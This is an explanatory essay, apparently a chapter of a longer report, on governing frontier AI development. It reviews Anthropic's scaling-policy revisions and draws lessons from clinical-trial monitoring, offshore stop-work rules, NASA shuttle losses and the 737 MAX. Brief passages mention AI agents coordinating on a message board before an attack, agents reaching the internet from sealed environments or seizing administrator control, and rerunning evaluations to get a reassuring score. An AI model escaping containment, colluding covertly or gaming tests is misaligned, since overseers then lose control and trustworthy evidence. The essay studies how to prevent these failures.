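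According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that AI companies' safety promises were worthless. They also asked why any other company would make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

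GovAI's researchers also disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and might give other companies an excuse to weaken their own rules. They came to see it more favourably because they doubted Anthropic would have kept the pledge, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they thought Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on its rivals, such as requiring the board to approve deployments above a certain capability level. Requiring board approval would have been a small burden and would have strengthened the authority to halt.

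In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe this sort of policy would make any frontier developer slow down significantly by itself. Later events partly contradict him. OpenAI restricted work on Astra under its framework, although it was already dealing with the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic paused general releases that November under a policy that no longer contained the old pledge, so removing the pledge did not prevent a pause, though it may have made one less likely.

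### The case for rules that can change

Karnofsky argued in 2024 for trying imperfect rules and revising them, because AI's risks are hard to measure in advance. Regulators can quantify a nuclear plant's risks partly because they focus on accidents that damage the reactor core. AI could cause harm in many more ways, and the most worrying systems did not yet exist, so researchers had no accidents to count. He found it unappealing either to stop developing AI until the research matured or to continue without rules.

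His later account of Anthropic partly supports his approach. The company set a goal of making its models hard to trick into helping with weapons, which required many departments to cooperate. He believes the policy made the models more robust. The company's security goal worked less well. Staff disagreed about whether it covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and the focus on a few prominent measures may have drawn effort away from routine ones.

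The goals for more capable models were so far out of reach that they created little urgency. Karnofsky compares this to running, where he gets a faster time by trying for a personal record than for a world record. He also warns that when a rule seems unreasonable, staff may follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

This is a good argument against fixing detailed safeguards years in advance. But software firms learn quickly from a rough product because their customers complain, while a safety rule can fail for months without anyone outside the company noticing. Auditors could report some of these failures. Companies that want to improve their rules by trial and error therefore need audits more, because they expect some of those rules to be wrong.

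### Signs that iteration has failed

Karnofsky suggested judging companies partly by how often they revise their frameworks, but a company can revise its framework often while weakening it. The direction and timing of the changes are more informative. Iteration has probably failed if a company repeatedly loosens rules just before they would apply, justifies the loosening by cost instead of new evidence about risk, or leaves the same questions open in version after version.

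Anthropic's reasons have been mixed. In May 2025, the month it activated its stronger safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover. It justified this on the basis of risk, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from users who got around the safeguards. Its reasons for dropping the pause pledge had more to do with rivals and feasibility. It dropped the pledge before reaching the levels that would have required a pause, but its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years.

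Anthropic has also struggled to define its threshold for automated AI research, which it revised in April and again in July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company's duty to commission an outside review depends on that threshold, unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

Other changes made the policy stricter, including the one that gave the Trust this power. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in its public reports. METR reviewed part of the February Risk Report before the policy required any outside review. Anthropic has mostly tightened its rules on disclosure and review and loosened the ones that could stop its work. A company protecting its own interests would probably do the same, but so might a conscientious company that believed Anthropic's arguments about halting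 unilaterally.

Outsiders could tell the difference more easily if companies said in advance what would make them stop. In February, Karnofsky wrote that he had a private document on the circumstances that would call for a unilateral pause, and that he might adapt it for publication. Even if the published version weren't binding, outsiders could use it to check whether those circumstances had arisen and how Anthropic responded.

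## Rules that name who stops: clinical trials and offshore drilling

Before a trial begins, medical researchers routinely write down which results would lead them to stop it. In US federal waters, oil companies must name one person on each offshore facility to make the final decisions, and must let any worker stop dangerous work. Both practices are relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when staff had seen warnings but had no clear rule about when to stop or who should decide.

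### The committee that sees the results

In a typical large drug trial, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo. They keep the assignments secret from the patients, the doctors and the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial). Secrecy stops people's hopes from affecting the results, but it also prevents the people running the trial from knowing whether more patients are dying on the drug than on the placebo.

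A data monitoring committee fills this gap. It is a small group of experts who see each treatment group's results during the trial. An advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed such committees in 1967. The US drug regulator, the FDA, explains how it thinks they should work in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of its 2006 guidance.

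The sponsor usually decides whether to stop a trial, with advice from the committee. After each review, the committee recommends continuing, changing, suspending or stopping the trial, and most often it recommends continuing. The sponsor can reject the recommendation, but the FDA may ask for the committee's records when the trial is complete, and a sponsor that ends a trial over safety must tell the FDA promptly. The FDA can also halt a trial itself.

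The committee formally has about as much power over a trial as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has over a release, but it is much more independent. The FDA recommends that members have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from payment for their committee work. People with strong known views about the treatment usually shouldn't serve either. However, the sponsor or the trial's steering committee generally appoints the members, which limits their independence.

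Only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports should see the comparative results. The sponsor may attend an open session on matters such as recruitment, but the committee discusses the results in a closed session. This mainly protects the trial from bias, but it also means the sponsor can't tone down bad results before they reach the committee, because it hasn't seen them.

A written charter sets out the committee's questions, its meeting schedule, the data it will receive and the recommendations it can make. The FDA wants every member to agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Members who have seen the results shouldn't redesign the trial, because they could steer it towards a particular answer.

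Many clinical trials have no data monitoring committee. US regulations require one only for certain emergency research without patients' consent, although the FDA strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious illness. In a short trial, most patients may have finished treatment before a committee can meet. The FDA suggests alternatives for such trials, such as planned pauses before doctors raise the dose.

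### Why researchers set the boundary beforehand

A committee that looks at the data often enough will probably see something striking by chance. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers will declare an effect if they see a difference so large that chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If they look once, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced looks, using the same test each time, the chance rises to about 14%, and with ten to about 19%.

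Statisticians solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used method in 1979. It sets a very strict threshold early on, when a few patients can swing the result, and loosens it as data accumulate. The boundaries below are for five looks. The z-score measures how far apart the two groups are, in units of the variation that chance alone would produce.

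| Look | Share of the data collected | z-score needed to stop | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The boundary at look k is a z-score of 2.04 × √(5/k), which is 2.04 at the fifth and final look. A single test at the end would need only 1.96, so the four earlier looks raise the final threshold slightly.

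In a hypothetical trial of a heart drug, the committee has results for 800 patients in each group at its second look. Eighty patients have died on the placebo and 57 on the drug. The death rates differ by 2.9 percentage points, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.4 points, so the z-score is about 2.1.

A researcher who had planned only one look would call this a success. The committee needs a z-score of 3.23 to recommend stopping, so it recommends continuing. If the death rates stay the same, the z-score will be about 2.5 at the third look, short of the boundary, and about 2.9 at the fourth, high enough for the committee to recommend stopping because the drug works. More patients will have died on the placebo in the meantime. That harm is easier to accept when everybody agreed on the boundary before they knew which group would be worse off.

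Committees usually need less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. They also weigh harm against benefit, because a drug that prevents many deaths may be worth a serious side effect. The boundary therefore guides committees' judgement but doesn't replace it.

### How the Women's Health Initiative stopped a trial

In one trial of the Women's Health Initiative, a large US study funded by the NIH, researchers gave 16,608 postmenopausal women either a placebo or a combination of the hormones oestrogen and progestin. Many doctors believed that the hormones protected the heart. The protocol made coronary heart disease the main measure of benefit and breast cancer the main measure of harm, according to *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer*, a later analysis of the study.

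The monitoring board first had to deal with a danger it hadn't expected. By late 1999, after five interim analyses, the women on hormones were having slightly more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, but no result had crossed a boundary. In *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative*, by Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, board members recall spending several years deliberating over what to recommend.

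In 2000 and 2001 the board recommended telling the participants that the hormones probably didn't protect the heart, but that the trial would continue because the overall balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*, a paper about a similar Estonian trial, records this recommendation. Telling the women gave them a chance to reconsider taking part while the board waited for better evidence.

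The board met for the tenth interim analysis on 31 May 2002. The investigators later reported that the breast cancer result had a z-score of 3.19 in the direction of harm, past the boundary of 2.32. The heart results were still within their boundaries. A global index, which counted each woman's first event from a list of major diseases and deaths, also pointed towards harm, with a z-score of 1.62.

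The investigators published these rates that July:

| Outcome | Cases per 10,000 women a year on hormones | On placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 |
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 |
| Any event in the global index | 170 | 151 |

The risk to each woman was small, but these were healthy women taking hormones to prevent disease, and on balance the hormones were causing it. The board unanimously recommended stopping the trial, and the NIH institute that sponsored it agreed. The trial stopped on 8 July, 38 days after the board met and about three years early.

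The board let a companion trial of oestrogen alone continue. By late 2003 no result had crossed a stopping boundary, and the board's members disagreed about whether to stop. The NIH, the trial's sponsor, ended it in early 2004 because oestrogen was increasing the risk of stroke without protecting the heart, as *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* reports. The sponsor's power to decide led to a more cautious outcome here, but a company with a financial stake in the drug might have used the same power to continue the trial.

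Stopping early also meant losing three more years of data, which might have helped to show whether the risks depend on when women start taking hormones. Most participants had started long after menopause, and subsequent analyses suggested that the risks may differ for women who start sooner, according to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*. The board could reasonably say that the hormones were doing more harm than good to the women in the trial, but its decision was not a sufficient basis for advising all other women.

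### Who was in command of the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean owned and BP had hired, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in US history.

A few hours earlier, the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. They reduced the pressure in the well and watched whether it rose again. It should have stayed at zero, but it climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch. After someone suggested a harmless explanation, the crew repeated the test through a different pipe, saw no flow and treated the test as a success. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that neither BP nor Transocean had a procedure for running this test or deciding what counted as a failure, and that no regulation required one.

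The Coast Guard's investigation found a separate problem in how command of the rig was split between two people. Transocean's installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the captain was in charge when it was moving or in an emergency. The Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, had allowed this because of a clerical error in classifying the rig.

When the explosions began, authority did not pass immediately to the captain. He asked the manager for permission to activate the emergency disconnect system, which was meant to seal the well and release the rig. The Coast Guard concluded that the confusion over who was in charge might have affected the decision to use the system. The confusion may not have changed the outcome, because the system failed when the crew did activate it.

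Both companies' policies already allowed workers on the rig to stop unsafe work. Federal investigators still concluded that the crew's failure to stop after several hazards and warnings had contributed to the blowout. A right to stop work is of little use if people don't recognise when to use it, or if a more senior colleague has a plausible reason to carry on.

### One person in charge, and everyone able to stop

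The government published its first rule on safety management that October, nearly six months after the explosion, according to Safety+Health's *Final rule requires oil rig safety management systems*. BOEMRE, the agency then in charge, said it intended to hold the operator accountable for the safety of the whole facility, including contractors' work. Its successor, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), added two kinds of authority in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013).

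Ultimate work authority is the power to make final decisions about activities on a facility. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* (30 CFR 250, subpart S), the operator must have a process for identifying the person who holds it, and everyone aboard must know who that is at all times, including when the responsibility passes to someone else. If several facilities are attached or working close together, one person must have authority over the entire operation. In an emergency, the person with ultimate work authority may take whatever action they judge most effective. These requirements seem well suited to preventing the confusion that the Coast Guard described.

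Every worker, including contractors, has stop-work authority, which allows them to stop a job or refuse a task when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The operator's procedures must let workers do this "without fear of reprisal", and anyone told to stop must do so immediately.

Only the person with ultimate work authority can decide that the danger is over, and someone must record the decision to resume work in writing as soon as practicable. So a new contractor can stop a job that only the most senior person on the facility can restart. This makes sense if an unnecessary stop delays work by a few hours and a mistaken restart could kill people.

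Operators must also have their safety systems audited by an accredited outside firm, first within two years of starting and then every three years. The lead auditor can't be affiliated with the operator, but the rest of the team may include the operator's staff. The operator sends BSEE the audit plan at least 30 days in advance, and BSEE can change the list of facilities the auditors will visit. Within 60 days after the audit ends, BSEE receives the findings and a plan for fixing each problem, with the name and job title of the person responsible for the fix.

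BSEE must approve the body that accredits the auditors, and can inspect that body. BSEE can also order an extra audit at the operator's expense or carry one out itself. But the operator ordinarily chooses its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest.

These audits wouldn't catch a misread pressure test on the day it happened. An auditor might have noticed months earlier that the company had no procedure for the test, if she had looked for one.

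### Whether the rules are used, and whether they work

There is little evidence on either question. The eCFR text of the rules requires operators to keep records of their stop-work training and of every decision to resume work, but it doesn't expressly require them to report how often anyone stops a job. Even if it did, a low number could mean either that the facility is safe or that workers are afraid to stop a job.

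It is also hard to tell whether the rules have prevented accidents, because the government introduced them alongside expanded inspections and tougher standards for well control and blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency. A fall in accidents could come from any of these changes or from less drilling. Nobody assigned the rules to some rigs at random, the way Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors in Gujarat.

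The absence of another disaster wouldn't prove much either. Suppose a blowout on this scale happens once every 20 years on average. Even if the 2013 rule had no effect, the chance of getting through the next 13 years without one would be about 52%.

The US Chemical Safety Board also criticized the offshore rules in 2016, in the final part of its investigation, for not requiring companies to reduce major risks as far as reasonably practicable. An operator could therefore have all the required procedures and pass its audit while running a larger risk than it needed to. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, it would pass a compliance review but might fail an adequacy review.

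The best argument for the two kinds of authority is that they directly address, at low cost, failures that investigators found. This is a decent reason to adopt them, but much weaker than evidence that they work.

### The offshore rules in 2026

The provisions on ultimate and stop-work authority were still in force in August 2026, unchanged since 2013. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) amended several other sections, including those on audits, and updated the industry standards that operators must follow.

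BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists a planned revision of the safety management rules that would adopt a newer industry standard, cover cybersecurity and update the audit requirements. It also lists a proposal to make future rules under the offshore drilling law expire after five years unless the government extends them. If that proposal takes effect first, the revised safety rules could have an expiry date.

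The agency is also changing. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the government separated the officials who enforce safety from those who lease areas for drilling, partly to avoid conflicts of interest. On 10 July 2026 the Interior Secretary ordered the two bureaus to merge. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* keeps all existing regulations in force and argues that the merger will reduce duplication and improve safety. It attributes the disaster mainly to companies' operational failures, not to how the government had organised its oversight.

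The presidential commission also strongly criticised the old agency's oversight. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators have warned that recombining the bureaus could harm safety. But the merger order leaves the collection of oil revenue with a separate office, so it doesn't completely restore the old arrangement.

The merger matters for audits because offshore operators also face frequent government inspections. Officials inspected oil and gas structures about 11,980 times in 2025, or roughly nine times for each of the nearly 1,300 offshore structures they oversee. The outside audit every three years therefore adds to government supervision. For an AI company, a similar audit might be the main outside check.

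The link between a bad audit and a halt is clearest in the Arctic. Operators drilling exploratory wells there must have an audit every year they drill, and BSEE may shut down all or part of their operations if they don't satisfactorily fix the problems it finds. Elsewhere, the safety management rules provide for notices of noncompliance, fines and steps towards disqualifying the operator. In August, the Interior Department (2026) proposed loosening parts of the Arctic drilling rules, including those on monitoring blowout preventers. Its summary doesn't mention the yearly audits.

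### What AI companies could borrow

A drug researcher who keeps checking trial data may eventually find a false effect. AI testing has the same statistical problem, but there it tends to favour the company, because a developer who keeps rerunning a worrying test may eventually get a reassuring score.

The invented company Larkspur, for example, treats five successes in 20 simulated break-ins as the sign of a dangerous model. If its model's true success rate is 25%, its average score will be five, but a single run will score below five about 41% of the time. If Larkspur runs the test three times, there is about an 80% chance that at least one run will score below five, and a manager who wants to launch can point to that run.

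A charter would remove this temptation. Before testing began, Larkspur would write down how many runs it would make, which tools the model would get, how it would combine the scores, and what would happen if the results disagreed. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon needed something similar when their two pressure tests disagreed. Larkspur could write such a charter even if scientists had not agreed on exactly where a model becomes dangerous.

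A company could also let an independent group see the data directly, as the committee does. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the overseers rely on reports written by managers and staff. A company couldn't keep test results secret the way a drug trial does, because its engineers need them to improve the model. But it could send the raw results to the independent group at the same time as it sends them to managers.

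Copying only the committee's power to advise would be less useful. A drug company that ignores its committee still has to persuade the FDA before it can sell the drug. A frontier developer generally doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a model, so its leadership can overrule its advisers with less risk. An AI company that adopted such a committee would therefore need to give it a veto, or at least promise to publish its advice.

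The offshore rules are more relevant to work inside the company. Under a similar rule at OpenAI, one known person would have had authority over all the connected systems, and both teams that noticed the agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack would have known to call that person.

OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for pausing after an alert resembles stop-work authority. The offshore rules also require a named person to decide on the restart and a written record of the decision. OpenAI has disclosed neither for its restarts in July and August. An AI company should probably also have someone outside the project check the reasons for restarting, because a rig's manager, like a head of research, answers to a company that loses money while work is stopped.

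A promise of no reprisals may matter even more in AI than offshore. A rig worker who ignores a gas leak may die in the explosion, so he has a strong reason to speak up even if it puts his job at risk. An engineer who stays silent about a dangerous model mostly endangers other people, while she alone bears the career risk of objecting. The offshore safety management rules don't say what happens to an operator that punishes someone for stopping work, so an AI company that wanted to reassure its staff would need to go further than those rules.

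### Where the comparison fails

A trial committee can count the harms it is watching for. The Women's Health Initiative had a list of diseases, thousands of women on a placebo for comparison, and enough cases to detect eight extra breast cancers per 10,000 women a year. A company worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon has no such count. It hopes to see no cases at all, and it can't compare the world with what would have happened without the model. It can set boundaries for test scores, but the scores are only indirect evidence of harm.

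Even the trial's board struggled with a danger it had not planned for. It took years to decide what to do about the heart results, and the boundary that finally led it to stop was for a different disease. AI developers should expect more such surprises, because new models can gain abilities and behaviors that nobody thought to test for. Developers may also have only a few weeks to decide before a launch, whereas the board met about every six months.

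The main hazards on a rig are familiar. Oil workers have known for more than a century that rising pressure can mean a blowout, and they know how to respond. Some AI hazards have recently become almost as easy to recognise. An agent that reaches the internet from a sealed environment, or takes administrator control of a system, has plainly done something it shouldn't. A company could list such events as automatic reasons to stop and train its staff to spot them.

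No comparable list exists for deciding whether to release a new model. The closest precedent may be the planned pause before doctors give patients a higher dose. A developer could require a named person's approval to continue at fixed points during training, before staff start using a model, and before each larger group of customers gets it. Work would stop without that approval. This would catch dangers that show up on a small scale first, but not those that appear only once a model has more access or more users.

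## When sign-off failed: the space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX

Requiring a named person's approval helps only if that person hears about the danger. NASA required several layers of written approval before each space shuttle flight, but it still lost two shuttles, each with seven people aboard. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX airliner after years of review, and 346 people then died in two crashes less than five months apart.

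### The night before Challenger's launch

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, worried that cold rubber would seal too slowly. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F.

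The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, traced what happened to this warning. At about 8:45 that evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah presented their case by telephone to NASA managers in Florida and at the Marshall centre in Alabama, which ran the booster project. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then asked Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, who said he could not recommend a launch either.

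NASA's managers pushed back. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 launches without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. But Hardy also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so at 10:30 p.m. Thiokol in effect had a veto.

Thiokol withdrew its objection to the launch within about half an hour. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether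 anyone on the line disagreed, and no one spoke up.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. An auditor paid by the company she audits has the same conflict of interest.

Lund also described pressure from a reversed burden of proof. Contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready to fly, but that evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The contractor couldn't prove this because damaged joints had held on earlier flights. When evidence is incomplete, whoever bears the burden of proof usually loses, so reversing it largely decided the outcome.

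Mulloy could point out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, that two bench tests at 30°F had gone well, and that Boisjoly admitted he could not quantify his concern. But the managers had compared only the flights with O-ring damage, and those had taken place in both cold and warm weather. When the Rogers Commission included the flights without damage, it found that O-rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

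If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission knew the results when it chose the temperature cutoff. Still, anyone with the flight records could have done the calculation that night.

### The officials who never heard

NASA managed the shuttle in numbered levels. The booster project was at Level III, the manager of the whole shuttle programme at Level II, and the head of space flight in Washington at Level I. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, decided not to take the dispute above Level III.

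At about 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, to warn him that rough seas might stop ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They didn't mention the O-rings. Aldrich, Jesse Moore at Level I, the launch director and the director of the launch site all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

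Mulloy explained that NASA had no launch rule on joint temperature, so nobody had broken one, and that Thiokol's second recommendation had resolved the matter. He may well have been following the rules as he understood them. An escalation rule that applies only when someone breaks a limit doesn't cover dangers for which nobody has set a limit. A better rule would have required every recommendation against launching to go to the most senior managers, even if it was later withdrawn.

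The top officials knew something about the problem. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall had briefed headquarters on the history of O-ring damage. They recommended that NASA keep flying, and headquarters accepted this. The commission found that the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

A second contractor, Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, also raised doubts. On the morning of the launch, it told NASA that because of ice on the launch pad it "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". NASA's director of shuttle engineering didn't take this as a recommendation to stop. The ice did not cause the accident. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but it also criticised NASA for seeming to ask a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe. A form with only two options would have made Rockwell choose between "go" and "no go".

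### Safety staff and waivers

No safety official took part in the teleconference, because nobody thought to invite one. The Rogers Commission called this part of its findings "the silent safety program". At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

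NASA had a formal way to stop flights. In April 1985, hot gas burned 0.171 inches into an O-ring in another of the booster's joints, more than twice the maximum depth engineers had predicted. NASA responded with a launch constraint, meaning the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The rules required his office to report constraints to Level II, but neither Level II nor Level I learned of this one.

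In December 1985, a Thiokol engineer asked for the O-ring problem to be marked closed, although nobody had fixed it. When the commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy said this entry was an error.

Each safe landing made the next waiver look more reasonable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving one round doesn't make the next one safer.

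### Columbia and the independent technical authority

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's Administrator. But in 1990 government auditors found that safety offices at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and NASA had not centralised the funding by 2003.

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had come off its fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in its left wing. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights. When a large piece came off in October 2002, they ordered an analysis, but two more shuttles flew before it was finished, and the second was Columbia. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get images of the wing,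 but managers did not obtain any.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributed the accident as much to NASA's culture and structure as to the foam. NASA had told the board in early briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that the agency did not work that way. NASA's staff, like the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, had a right to stop work, but that right did not prevent either accident.

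The board identified schedule pressure as one of the causes. NASA had promised to complete a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to the date. A delay to investigate the foam would have put that date at risk. The board believed that the pressure had gradually affected which problems managers considered worth stopping for, though it did not think they had knowingly put the deadline ahead of the crew's lives.

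The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority with complete control over technical requirements and any waivers to them. Its summary, published by Spaceflight Now, also called for a separate organisation to oversee safety at every level. Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under this system, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint and would have had to persuade an engineer whose budget did not depend on the next launch.

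In 2002, a task force had suggested the simpler step of giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this was imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop preparations for a launch.

NASA set up a technical authority under its chief engineer in 2005 and reorganised it the following year. Engineering, safety and medical officials now have their own lines of authority, with funding separate from the programmes they check. Their disputes with programme managers can go up to the Administrator. These changes did not quickly solve the foam problem. An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 return-to-flight recommendations, according to btw.media, and the next shuttle to fly lost another large piece of foam.

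In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against the next launch because more foam might come off. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing. The shuttle flew and returned safely.

The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, just as the earlier flights hadn't proved the O-rings safe. But unlike Moore and Aldrich in 1986, he knew who objected and why, and he took public responsibility for the risk. Even without a veto, an independent authority can at least help ensure that whoever makes the decision knows the objections and publicly accepts responsibility.

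### How Boeing employees certified a Boeing aircraft

The FAA has let people in industry approve aircraft on its behalf for decades, because it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. It used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers, and they reported to the FAA. In 2009 Boeing joined a system called Organization Designation Authorization, in which the FAA authorised the company, and Boeing selected and managed the employees who acted for the regulator. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this system, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

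The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as work on the aircraft progressed. By November 2016, it had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans, which set out how a manufacturer will show that each part of a design meets the rules, according to a 2020 report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

One of the new features was flight-control software called MCAS. The MAX's larger engines could push its nose up in some manoeuvres, and MCAS pushed it down again by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing told the FAA about the first version, which could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time. A single faulty sensor could now trigger the software repeatedly.

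The inspector general found that Boeing did not send certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not.

Boeing had commercial reasons to make MCAS seem minor. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX describes a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an extension of an existing system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

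In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. The House committee also found that at least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, and it found no evidence that any of them had told the regulator.

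They may have stayed silent partly because they worked for Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly triggered MCAS until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Most MAX pilots had never heard of the software.

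The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned MCAS. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

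Key FAA officials lacked information before the first crash, but before the second they had an alarming estimate of the risk and the power to ground the fleet. They decided that the warning to pilots would keep the risk acceptable for the few months that Boeing needed. Better escalation would not have corrected this judgement, though an outside reviewer might have asked why pilots would respond well to an emergency that an experienced crew had just failed to handle.

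### Reform, and delegation in 2026

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it can delegate approval of certain critical features.

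Two months later, the inspector general warned that Boeing's arrangements still didn't ensure that these employees were independent enough. An expert panel set up under the act reached a similar conclusion in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. By then, Boeing had reorganised the unit to reduce opportunities for retaliation. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first, and that some employees hesitated to report safety concerns because they feared retaliation. It also found that senior managers and other employees viewed the company's safety culture differently.

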